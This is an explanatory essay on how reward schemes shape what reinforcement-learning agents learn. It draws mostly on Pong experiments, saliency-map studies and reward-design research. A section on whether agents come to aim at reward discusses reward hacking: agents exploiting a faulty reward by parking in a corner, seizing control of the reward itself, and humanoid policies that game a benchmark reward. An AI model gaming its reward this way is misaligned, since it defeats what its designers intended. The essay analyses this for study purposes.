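Some researchers add such a pressure deliberately by training the network to place states close together when their rewards and futures are similar. They measure that similarity with a graded distance called a bisimulation metric, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) treats the exact test as infeasible in complex environments but useful as a guide.

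### When rewards almost never come

If an agent has never received a reward, a method that groups states by their observed rewards has no basis for separating any of the states the agent has visited. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that something similar can happen in networks that are not explicitly trained to merge states.

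Let Φ be a table with one row per state, holding the activities of the network's last hidden layer, and let w be the weights that turn a row into a value estimate. In a simplified model, with learning in continuous time, the table changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \alpha\,(R + \gamma P \Phi w - \Phi w)\,w^\top$$

R lists the expected reward in each state, and P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the current policy. The bracket is the prediction error. If R is zero, training pulls each state's estimate towards the discounted estimate of the states that follow, and the only estimates that satisfy this everywhere are zero. With one set of output weights, the activities shrink only in the direction of w. With very many independent sets, they shrink in every direction, and after suitable scaling the solution is

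$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

where I is the identity matrix. This goes to zero for every state.

The differences between states disappear first. Suppose there are two states, and each leads to the other a quarter of the time. With γ = 0.99, the part the two rows share shrinks at a rate of 0.01, and the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 0.505. After ten units of training time, about 90% of the shared part remains but less than 1% of the difference does, so the agent can barely tell the two states apart.

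The proof assumes infinitely many output heads with fixed weights, a fixed policy and a reward of exactly zero. Lyle and colleagues note that real networks learn in finite steps and usually lack such a collection of outputs. They still expected the problem to be worst in QR-DQN, a relative of DQN with many separate outputs, when rewards are rare.

Their Atari experiments were consistent with this. They recorded the last layer's activities for 5,000 game states and counted the independent directions in which these activities were more than negligible, a number they call the feature rank. They trained three agents for each combination of algorithm and game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the rank fell in several agents, with the worst collapse in QR-DQN. In Pong, where rewards are frequent, the rank stayed higher. They also made Pong's rewards rarer by removing the −1 for losing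 a point, and one agent in that version learned to play only after its representation had recovered from a collapse.

This is a correlation, but Lyle and colleagues also tested a remedy. They gave the network ten extra outputs and penalised it when these drifted from targets set before training. With this remedy, a double DQN agent that otherwise never earned a reward in Montezuma's Revenge eventually outscored Rainbow, a stronger agent trained without it. Simply giving Rainbow's network extra random features did not help, which suggests that the benefit came from changing how the whole network learned. The remedy slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed much of the slowdown. The changes in rank varied considerably across the 57 Atari games.

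Follow-up work found problems less extreme than complete collapse. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) reports that agents tend to memorise individual situations because their early prediction targets have little structure. Distillation, which trains a second network to copy the first, may help.

Collapse probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the two Pong rewards. Both schemes give −1 for a miss, and an untrained agent misses the ball constantly, so it receives rewards early in training under either scheme.

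### Does the agent come to aim at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so builds up the computations behind them. Turner therefore disputes the common description of agents trained this way as trying to maximise their reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin develops ways of recognising and carrying rubbish, but it need not develop any interest in the reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers the reward when it can have either the reward or the finished task, but not both.

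Turner argues that training selects for high reward and equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. Turner also gives the example of evolution, which selected for genetic success without producing animals that aim at it.

A simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows traits spreading in this way. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its reward, and a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common during training if it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer if the correlation was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. This fits Turner's argument, but it also means that reward-seeking could spread if the agent already sometimes sought reward and earned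 more when it did.

In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that training should gradually favour agents that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded over agents that try to complete the intended task. He says real reward schemes never match the task perfectly, and where the two differ, an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world earns more reward by the first approach. Christiano also thinks humans are weak evidence for Turner's side, because human brains seem to do much more than reward learning.

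Much of the disagreement is about whether the agent ever tries the actions that would teach it to seek reward. Turner argues that a capable agent with other aims would avoid these actions, as people avoid addictive drugs, because it could foresee that they would change what it wants. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, objects that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the higher reward, and would go for it. Lukas Finnveden suggests that Turner's story is plausible if reward and task differ only in extreme cases, such as the agent seizing control of the reward itself, but less plausible if small differences are common, because the agent then keeps gaining by working out what earns reward.

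*Reward Function Design* describes how the learned value estimate can differ from the actual reward in actor-critic agents that plan ahead. Such an agent uses the estimate to judge a plan, and the reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. The estimate may be wrong about unfamiliar plans if training stops early. With enough training, it may fit the reward so closely that the agent exploits every error in the reward.

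Suppose a faulty version of Pong rewards hits but also gives +1 at every step while the agent's paddle is in the top corner. If the agent happens to move into the corner during training, both sides expect it to learn to stay there. They disagree about an agent that has never tried the corner but understands the game well enough to infer the fault. Turner's view implies that it will probably keep hitting balls and may even avoid the corner. Christiano's implies that it will probably go to the corner if its training contained many smaller mismatches between reward and task. The usual Pong networks can discover the fault only by moving into the corner, so experiments with them can't settle the dispute.

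*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows Turner's claim to the statement that current training methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. This narrower claim follows from the update rule, which strengthens whatever was active when the reward came, including the unit for the opponent's paddle. Training may still produce reward-seeking, and how often it does is an empirical question. Turner's essay leaves that question open for language models, which learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins.

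## Experiments that change the reward and measure play

The simplest way to measure how a reward scheme affects play is to train agents under several schemes and count events on the screen. Tampuu and colleagues did this in Pong with two DQN agents that learned at the same time by playing each other.

### Two learners and one adjustable reward

A player who concedes always receives −1, and only the reward for scoring, ρ (rho), varies, from +1 to −1. At ρ = 1 the scheme is the scoring reward, and one player's gain is the other's loss. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out of play, whoever missed it. None of the schemes rewards hitting the ball.

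The rescaling mentioned earlier matters most around ρ = 0, where the only reward left is the −1 for conceding. Rescaling doubles that penalty relative to ρ = 1. Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the size of the prediction errors that drive learning.

Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps, or 12.5 million steps in all. The agents began by acting at random, and the share of random actions fell to 5% over the first million steps and stayed there. After each epoch, the two networks played ten test games with 1% random actions. The researchers took three measures from the console's memory: how many times the ball bounced off a paddle before someone scored, how many times it hit the top or bottom wall per paddle bounce, and how many steps passed before the next serve.

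The averages below come from an earlier round of the experiment by the same group. There is no mention of rescaling in the description of that round, but the later, rescaled runs show the same broad pattern.

| ρ (reward for scoring) | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Serving time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
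| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

### Why the agents stopped serving

In this version of Pong, the player who has just scored has to press a button to put the ball back in play. An agent that never chooses to press it will still serve by accident about once every 400 steps, because one test action in a hundred is random and a quarter of the random actions are the serve. Most of the serving times at ρ of 0 or below are close to 400 steps, which shows that these agents had learned not to serve.

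When ρ is 0 or negative, no exchange can end in a positive reward, so a player holding the ball has nothing to gain by serving. Stalling only delays the penalty, but discounting makes a delayed penalty count for less. During training, 5% of actions are random, so a stalling player serves by accident after about 80 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty delayed by 80 steps counts for 0.45 of its full value.

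When ρ is between 0 and 1, the incentives are mixed. Two equally good players can each expect (ρ − 1)/2 from an exchange, which is −0.25 at ρ = 0.5, so on average stalling would still be better. The agents trained at ρ = 0.5 nevertheless served after about 148 steps. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving can be worthwhile at particular moments, such as when the opponent is badly placed. The agents may also have served because they overestimated their chances. At ρ = 1, equal players should expect a return of about zero, but in most situations both networks predicted about 0.5. Q-learning has a known bias toward such overestimates.

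### Why the rallies became endless

At ρ = −1 the ball crossed the screen almost horizontally and hardly ever touched a wall, as one would expect when each agent does better if the other returns the ball. At ρ = 1 the agents kept using angled shots, which are harder to reach.

In the longest rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball back and forth along it. When a random action pushed a paddle down, the agent moved it straight back up. The edge is a good place to wait because random actions can only move a paddle there down. The agents weren't rewarded for standing at the edge. The position helps because 5% of actions in training were random, which is a feature of the learning method and not of Pong.

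The averages for the last two rows are a little misleading. At ρ = −1, the mean is 655 bounces with a spread of about 543, because some exchanges end early and others go on almost indefinitely. In the rescaled runs, every game at ρ = −1 reached the stable rally at some point, but not in every exchange. At ρ = −0.75, two of the ten games never reached it.

For perfect players, endless rallying would be the best policy at any negative ρ, since it avoids every penalty. The trained agents learned it only at ρ = −0.75 and below. Tampuu and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited skill. If one player is likely to miss soon, each agent does better when the opponent misses. At ρ = −0.25, the penalty is 0.25 for scoring and 1 for conceding. At ρ = −0.75, the difference between the penalties is only 0.25, so an agent has much less to gain by competing. Coordination probably matters too,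 because an agent that starts playing safe shots gains little while its opponent still attacks.

*How friendly is your AI?*, a popular account of the work written for Robohub by members of the group, describes the transition from competition to cooperation as smooth. This fits the serving times for positive ρ but not the length of rallies, which jumps from about 6 bounces to about 410 between one value of ρ and the next. In the worked example of a rally with a hit bonus, the best play also changed abruptly, though for a different reason.

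These penalised agents look like the ones that the hitting reward should produce, since both kinds keep the ball in play. But they should differ between rallies. An agent rewarded for hits earns nothing while it waits, so it should serve at once, whereas the penalised agents avoid serving. Measuring only rally length would miss this difference.

Wall bounces are a less reliable measure. The ball often leaves the serve at a steep angle and hits a wall before it reaches a player, so the ratio is too high when rallies are short. This may partly explain why ρ = 0.25, which has some of the shortest rallies, also has the highest ratio in the table.

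### How much the Pong experiment can carry

The ten games per setting used different random seeds but appear to have been played by the same two trained networks. If so, they show how much one pair's play varies from game to game, but not whether a second pair trained under the same scheme would play the same way. The large effects, such as the refusal to serve, appear across several neighbouring values of ρ, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The dip to about four bounces around ρ = 0 is less certain. Because the rewards were not rescaled, they were also weakest there, and the agents may have learned less.

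The experiment changed ρ for both players at once, so an agent trained at ρ = −1 had both a different reward and a partner that sent back flat, easy balls. The results therefore show how a reward scheme affects a pair of learners, but not how much of the change would have occurred if a single agent had trained against a fixed opponent.

The opponent can greatly affect what an agent learns even when the reward stays the same. Tampuu and colleagues compared their competitive agent, trained against another learner, with a DQN agent trained on the same scoring reward against the game's built-in opponent. After 50 epochs, the competitive agent beat the DQN agent by an average of 21 to 2. They then tested both against a simple program that keeps its paddle level with the ball, in four versions that differed in how often the program could choose a new movement. The DQN agent lost on average to all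 four, while the competitive agent beat three and lost to the quickest by only 1.3 points. The DQN agent had apparently learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, which earned as much scoring reward as sound play but did not work against the other opponents.

The three measures are also coarse. Tampuu and colleagues wanted to record the speed of the ball and how often the agents hit it with the side of the paddle, but could not get these from the console's memory. They did examine the networks' predicted returns, though not the layers between input and output. The predicted returns fell when a fast ball approached, in both competitive and cooperative agents, so ball speed, or something correlated with it, seems to affect the output under both rewards.

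The Pong researchers announced plans to use guided backpropagation, a gradient-based way of making saliency maps, to compare the visual features that activate hidden units in competitive and cooperative agents. No such comparison seems to have appeared. The nearest follow-up is *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), by a group that includes three of the Pong researchers. It uses a different task, in which several agents have to spread out over different spots in a two-dimensional world. The researchers could decode the other agents' goals from an agent's hidden layers with a linear probe. They also found that the agents had developed preferences for particular spots, which hurt their performance when some of their partners were replaced with agents whose goals were fixed. These results concern what agents represent about each other,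 so they do not show whether competitive and cooperative Pong agents respond to different visual features.

### Searching for the reward that works best

Tampuu and colleagues chose their reward schemes by hand and watched what came out. One can also work in the other direction, by fixing a measure of success and searching for the reward that produces the most successful agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set up the problem this way. They separate the reward, which the agent learns from, from the fitness, by which the designer judges the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the problem as

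$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a given learning procedure produces in environment M under reward R, and F is the fitness of that policy. The formula includes the learning procedure, so the best reward may differ between a fast learner and a slow one. In Pong, F could be the final margin and R could vary in the size of the hit bonus. A small bonus might be best after a short training run, because it speeds up learning, but make no difference after a long one.

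Singh and colleagues set one of their worlds on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness goes up by 1 on every step when it is not hungry. A meal keeps hunger away for only one step, and the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. If the food is five moves from the water, an agent that drinks and walks straight to the food has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of arriving while it can still eat, and it gets about six meals per trip on average. An agent that moves at random will seldom drink and then reach the food in time, so it has little chance to learn that water is useful.

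Singh and colleagues searched a grid of candidate rewards that assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained a Q-learning agent under every candidate and kept the reward whose agent gathered the most fitness over its lifetime. The best rewards treated thirst as bad in itself, although thirst does not count toward fitness, and they outperformed a reward equal to fitness.

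This rewards a means to the goal, which the theory gives good reason to worry about. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, the agent can collect a lot of reward by standing at the water and drinking. The search avoids this problem because it scores each reward by the behaviour it leads to, and so rejects one that keeps the agent at the water. A designer who writes down one bonus and never checks the resulting behaviour could miss the problem.

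An agent with unlimited time and computing power would gain nothing from a different reward, because it could directly find the policy with the highest fitness. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, describes later work by Sorg, Singh and Lewis in which an agent with limited reasoning does poorly on a task when it pursues the task's own reward, and a different reward can make up for the limitation. According to the survey, a different reward can sometimes also compensate for what the agent cannot see.

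Trying every candidate reward is practical only in tiny worlds. Sorg and colleagues improved the reward by gradient steps while the agent was acting, and others evolved small reward programs. More recently, researchers have had language models write the reward as computer code, trained agents on it, and had the models revise it based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces this line of work and gives an example in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions for the task, and PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

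A search of this kind is only as good as its measure of fitness. In the same paper, two people rated the behaviour of simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written policy that hopped backwards earned about as much. Separating reward from fitness therefore moves the problem of specifying what the designer wants from the reward to the fitness measure F, which somebody still has to write down.

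### One network for a family of rewards

Each agent so far learned under one reward, so comparing rewards also means comparing separately trained networks. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train a single network on many rewards and give it the current reward scheme as an input, which networks normally don't receive.

The method needs a reward that is made up of components:

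$$r_\psi(s,a) = f(\psi, c_1(s,a), \dots, c_k(s,a))$$

The components c are quantities such as forward speed or the effort a movement takes, and ψ determines how they are combined. In Pong, the components could be a hit, a point won and a point lost. Weights of 0, 1 and −1 would give the scoring reward, and weights of 1, 0 and −1 would give the hitting reward.

While it acts, the agent always follows the reward the designer cares about. The program stores the reward components of each step instead of a finished reward. When it later trains on a stored step, it uses the original ψ about half the time and an alternative ψ otherwise. It computes the reward under the chosen ψ and updates the network with that ψ as an input. In one version, the alternatives multiply each original weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4. In another, they are the rewards of related tasks, such as standing and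 walking for an agent learning to run.

Training with the extra rewards improved performance on the original reward by about 10% on 23 simulated control tasks, with no extra experience. The gain was similar on nine tasks in which the agent learns from images. Performance fell when Nauman and colleagues removed the input that identifies which reward applies. The method also requires a large enough value-estimating network. There was no gain with 0.3 million parameters in that network, but a clear one with 2.5 million.

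The most useful extra rewards were often the ones least like the original. Across 48 pairings of a task with an alternative reward, the correlation between similarity and benefit was −0.41. Individual effects ranged from a loss of 5% to a gain of 10%, so a designer can't assume that a particular extra reward will help. Nauman and colleagues also found that the original and alternative rewards pushed the value network's weights in opposing directions 51% of the time in ordinary training and 7% of the time with their method. They suggest that the network may have learned representations that suit several rewards at once, but they say the measurement does not establish this as the cause of the improvement.

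Changing ψ after training changes the agent's behaviour without further learning. In three tasks, the alternative rewards were for a different speed, a different standing height or less effort. Average performance on them was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for agents trained only on the original reward. Control weakened as the rewarded behaviour moved further from the original, as might be expected when all the experience came from pursuing the original reward. A Pong agent that collects its experience by playing to win would have few long rallies in memory and might learn little about how to keep one going.

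A researcher could test a network of this kind on Pong by showing it one screen, switching ψ from scoring to hitting, and seeing what changes inside the network. Nobody seems to have tried this. The result would not settle what two separate agents learn, because a network trained on both rewards may keep information that a network trained on only one would have dropped.

### What play leaves open

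Once the ball is travelling flat along the top edge, an agent that pressed "up" on every step would keep the cooperative rally going as well as one that tracked the ball. It would also correct for random movements as the trained agents did. The trained agents may be tracking the ball, as they appear to be, but none of the three measures distinguishes an agent that watches the ball from one that has stopped looking.

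*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a case of misreading play. Its Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. To the researchers, the agent seemed to lure the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. After examining saliency maps, they concluded that it was probably exploiting the fact that the game always responds in the same way, using a precise series of movements that reliably won a point. That is also an interpretation. Both accounts predict the same winning shots in ordinary play, so distinguishing them would require a test in which they predict different results, such as starting the opponent from an unexpected position.

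## Experiments that change the reward and measure attention in Pong

In their own version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues served the ball in a random direction to stop agents from memorising a winning series of movements. They varied which events earned a reward and used saliency maps to measure the agents' attention to each object on the screen. The study first appeared in November 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), a workshop paper, reported an earlier round of the work, including a test of the displayed score that is directly relevant to reliance.

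### One ball, an unpaid ball and a paid ball

Each agent learned one of three games. All three have a main ball that the scoring reward applies to, and two add an extra ball.

| Game | Reward for the main ball | Reward for the extra ball | Extra ball at the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ball | Scoring reward | (no extra ball) | (no extra ball) |
| Distractor | Scoring reward | None | Bounces off |
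| Dual-ball | Scoring reward | Hitting reward | Passes through |

The hitting reward applies only to the extra ball in the dual-ball game. No agent played ordinary one-ball Pong with the hitting reward, so the study does not directly compare it with the scoring reward.

A simple program keeps the opponent's paddle level with the main ball and ignores the extra one. Only a point on the main ball ends the rally and brings a new serve. At the serve, both balls start in the middle of the screen and move in the same horizontal direction, but one goes up and the other down. If they are heading for the agent, they arrive together at different heights, so the agent has to choose which to hit.

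All the agents, 50 for each game, learned with A2C.

### How relevance propagation divides the credit

The main saliency method in the study is layer-wise relevance propagation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it to explain the answers of image classifiers. They call the credit that the method passes back through the network relevance, and its total has to stay the same from layer to layer. In the basic rule, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes this much to its input $i$:

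$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of the input and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, so each input gets credit in proportion to what it contributed.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and two inputs. One responds to the ball and contributes 0.6 (an activity of 1.0 times a weight of 0.6). The other responds to the opponent's paddle and contributes 0.2 (0.5 times 0.4). The unit's relevance is split in proportion to these contributions, so the ball input receives 0.8 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.6 and the paddle input receives 0.2. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives the saliency map.

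Negative weights make it harder to divide a unit's relevance among its inputs. If the paddle's weight is −0.4 instead, the contributions are 0.6 and −0.2, which add up to 0.4. Suppose the unit's relevance is also 0.4. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a family of rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. In these rules, α scales the relevance assigned for positive contributions, β scales the relevance subtracted for negative ones, and α − β must equal 1.

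| Rule | Ball input | Opponent's paddle input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

For Pong, Beylier and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. If the opponent's paddle matters only because it suppresses a unit, it gets no credit through that unit, however much it changes the agent's behaviour. A low attention figure therefore does not prove that an object is unimportant.

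*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) had already used relevance propagation on Atari agents. It followed how a DQN agent playing Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall, learned to aim for a tunnel through the bricks. Beylier and colleagues added a way to turn relevance maps into numbers that they could compare across many agents and many moments in training.

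### From a saliency map to an attention profile

The calculation has two passes. The first pass runs from the action scores to the 512-unit layer and gives each unit a relevance. The program keeps only the most relevant units, enough to cover a set share of the total (90% in the 2024 version). For each unit it keeps, a second pass runs down to the pixels and shows which parts of the image made that unit active. The program then adds up the results for each object. In slightly simplified notation, the attention to an object $o$ is

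$$h(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of images, $S$ is the set of units kept, $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to unit $k$. Dividing by $Z$ makes the shares of all the objects add up to 1.

This example uses invented figures for one image and two units. The first unit has a relevance of 0.7, of which 80% traces back to the ball and 20% to the agent's paddle. The second has a relevance of 0.3, of which 10% traces back to the ball and 90% to the opponent's paddle. The ball's share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The opponent's paddle has a share of 0.27, and the agent's paddle has 0.14.

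The first pass starts from the actor's output, so the profile reflects the choice of action rather than the critic's prediction of return. This helps with the ambiguity that arises when the actor and critic share layers. Some irrelevant influence can remain because the first pass starts from the scores of all the actions together. A unit that raises every score equally can get credit even though it doesn't change the action probabilities.

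Beylier and colleagues computed each profile on the same 50 images throughout training, so any change in the profile had to come from the network, not from the agent reaching new situations. They also varied the number of images between 5 and 200 and found that the overall pattern held even for small sets.

The 2024 metric used 150 images, all chosen so that every object was visible and none overlapped. It averaged the relevance over an object's pixels, leaving out those with zero relevance, whereas the later version adds it up. If a ball has 4 pixels with a relevance of 0.10 each and a paddle has 32 pixels with 0.02 each, the paddle scores higher by the sum (0.64 to 0.40) but the ball scores higher by the average (0.10 to 0.02). The choice of metric can therefore determine whether an agent appears to attend more to the ball or to a paddle, though it should matter much less when comparing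 two balls of the same size.

### The order in which attention developed

Beylier and colleagues measured the attention profiles of ten agents per game at regular intervals during training. In all three games, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the moving ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to the agent's own paddle. The last shift came late and coincided with a rise in performance. Early in training, the profiles hardly distinguished between objects that look alike, such as the two balls, but they distinguished them more clearly later.

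It makes sense that the agent's own paddle matters to a competent player, which has to compare the paddle's height with the ball's to decide whether to move up or down. A second metric in the 2024 paper by Beylier and colleagues measures which objects a unit responds to together. In trained agents, the common combinations were the balls alone, the balls with the agent's paddle, and the balls with the opponent's paddle.

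The early attention to the scores probably has little to do with learning. An untrained network has random filters, and the score digits are bright shapes with many edges, so they are likely to produce a lot of activity. An additional experiment by Beylier and colleagues supports this explanation. When they doubled the size of the ball, the profile showed much more attention to the ball even before training.

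The sequence occurred in all three games, so the extra ball's reward cannot have caused it. The games differed in where attention ended up.

### Attention moved to the ball that paid for hits

At the end of training, agents in the single-ball and distractor games attended mostly to the main ball. Agents in the dual-ball game attended more to the extra ball. In 2024 the researchers had described this preference as only slight.

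Beylier and colleagues tested the difference between the distractor game and the dual-ball game with a statistic called ANOSIM, short for analysis of similarities. It asks whether agents from the same game have more similar profiles than agents from different games. The first step is to measure the distance between every pair of profiles and rank the distances from smallest to largest. The statistic compares the average rank of pairs from different games, $\bar r_B$, with the average rank of pairs from the same game, $\bar r_W$:

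$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{n(n-1)/4}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents. The textbook chapter *ANOSIM* (UW Pressbooks) works through an example with six samples in two groups. The average rank of the distances is 3.5 within groups and 11 between them, and the divisor is 6 × 5/4 = 7.5, so R = (11 − 3.5)/7.5 = 1. This is the maximum, which means every distance within a group is smaller than every distance between groups. If the groups were mixed at random, R would be near 0.

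The 50 agents from each game gave 4,950 pairs in total, and R was 0.97, which corresponds to an average rank of about 1,263 for pairs from the same game and 3,664 for pairs from different games. With few exceptions, two agents from the same game were more alike than two from different games. Chance differences between training runs could not plausibly explain this.

The reported p-value of 0.01 is the lowest the test could give. The software, scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, shuffles the game labels at random, recalculates R, and counts how often the shuffled data gives an R at least as high as the real data. Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles. The real labelling counts as one more arrangement, so p is 1/100 even if no shuffle matches it. An example in the software's documentation also uses 99 shuffles and reports a p-value of 0.67, or 67/100. More shuffles would almost certainly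 have given Beylier and colleagues a far smaller p-value.

An R of 0.97 describes how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are. PRIMER-e's *PERMANOVA versus ANOSIM* explains that the statistic uses only the ranks of the distances, so it stays the same if the distances change but their order doesn't. If every agent in the distractor game gave the extra ball between 20.0% and 20.1% of its attention, every agent in the dual-ball game gave it between 22.0% and 22.1%, and nothing else differed, R would be 1 despite a shift of only two percentage points.

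The test also uses the whole profile, including both paddles and both displayed scores, so the difference between the games may not lie only in the balls. The 2024 metric showed more attention to the displayed scores in the dual-ball game than in the other two.

### Other saliency methods gave the same preference

To check that the result wasn't a quirk of one saliency method, Beylier and colleagues repeated the measurement on 50 agents per game with three others: a plain gradient method, a perturbation method, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. All three showed the same preference, for the main ball in the distractor game and for the extra ball in the dual-ball game. The difference was clearest with relevance propagation. The other methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, which left less for the objects.

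The three alternative methods attributed considerably more attention to the agent's own score than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that this is a measurement error caused by the alternatives' blurrier maps. When the agent's paddle is near the top wall, some of its saliency may spill onto the digits there. This explanation may well be right for many agents, but a test in the 2024 paper showed that the displayed score can affect how agents play the dual-ball game.

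### A forced choice between two balls

The researchers also tested whether agents that attend more to a ball are more likely to hit it. They set up 100 situations in which the two balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent can hit at most one. The starting positions and velocities vary between trials, so an agent can't keep hitting one of the balls without some information about where it is going. The test is therefore stronger evidence than a saliency map that an agent relies on that information.

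In the later study, 20 trained agents from each game took the test, and they mostly hit the ball they had attended to more. Some of this agreement would appear even if attention and choice were only loosely connected, because the dual-ball game makes agents both attend to the extra ball and play it, so pooling agents from different games would produce a correlation. It would be more informative to test whether, within one game, the agents that attended most to the extra ball also chose it most often.

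Agents in the distractor game still attended to the extra ball and sometimes hit it. This is a mistake for them, because hitting the extra ball earns nothing and, if both balls arrive together, lets the main ball past, which loses a point. A few of these hits may be accidents, in which the agent went for the main ball, misjudged it and hit the other by chance.

Beylier and colleagues take the remaining attention as a sign that the agents had not fully learned to ignore a ball that earns nothing. An agent might also attend to that ball because its position reveals where the main ball is. After a serve, the two balls are mirror images until one of them reaches a paddle, so if the extra ball is 20 pixels above the middle of the screen, the main ball is 20 pixels below it. An agent could therefore use either ball to work out where the main one will arrive, much as an agent in Atari Pong can use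 the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball.

The other reason is that the balls look nearly the same in the images the network receives. One is white and the other yellow, but the program converts each image to grey before passing it to the agent. On a scale from 0 to 255, the white ball has a brightness of 236, and the usual conversion formula gives the yellow ball a brightness of about 226, so a filter that responds to one will respond to the other. To tell them apart, the agent has to use this small difference in brightness, the way the balls move, or the fact that the opponent's paddle stays level with the main ball.

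Beylier and colleagues trained 20 more agents per game with the two balls' colours swapped, and the pattern of attention stayed the same. So the agents were not simply drawn to the brighter ball. But the two greys were so close that brightness was never a very likely explanation for the preference. The swap also doesn't control for differences in how the balls move.

### Agents that chose by the score

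In 2024 Beylier and colleagues noticed that agents in the dual-ball game attended to the displayed scores, and they tested whether the scores changed the agents' behavior. They ran the forced-choice test on all 50 agents with every combination of scores, from 0 to 20 for the opponent and from 0 to 40 for the agent. Each of the 861 combinations used the same 100 trajectories, for a total of 86,100 trials per agent. Only the digits differed between combinations, so any consistent change in an agent's choices had to come from them.

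The choices changed in different ways for different agents. The researchers sorted the agents into five groups by their pattern of choices. Agents in one group mostly played the main ball until their own displayed score came close to 40, then tended to switch to the extra ball. In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent's displayed score was below or above 10.

Some sensitivity to the score could be sensible. The game ends when the agent reaches 41 points, so at 40 almost no play remains and keeping the main ball in play is worth less. It is hard to think of a similar reason for switching when the opponent reaches 10, because a discount factor of 0.99 makes the agent look ahead only about a hundred steps, and the end of the game is normally much further away. More likely, the digits happened to correlate with something useful during training, or they had an arbitrary effect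 on the network that never reduced the agent's reward enough for training to remove it.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers rescaled each agent's results to remove differences in average preference before grouping the agents. After rescaling, an agent whose rate of choosing the main ball moves between 10% and 12% can look the same as one whose rate moves between 10% and 90%. Still, this is the most direct evidence of reliance in either paper's work on Pong, because the researchers altered one feature and watched behaviour change. Agents trained with the same reward scheme but different random starting points relied on the scoreboard in different ways, so a designer could not have predicted from the reward scheme alone how a given agent would use it.

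### What else changed along with the reward

Beylier and colleagues conclude from the separation between the games that reward structures shaped attention. However, only some of the differences between the dual-ball game and the distractor game concern the reward.

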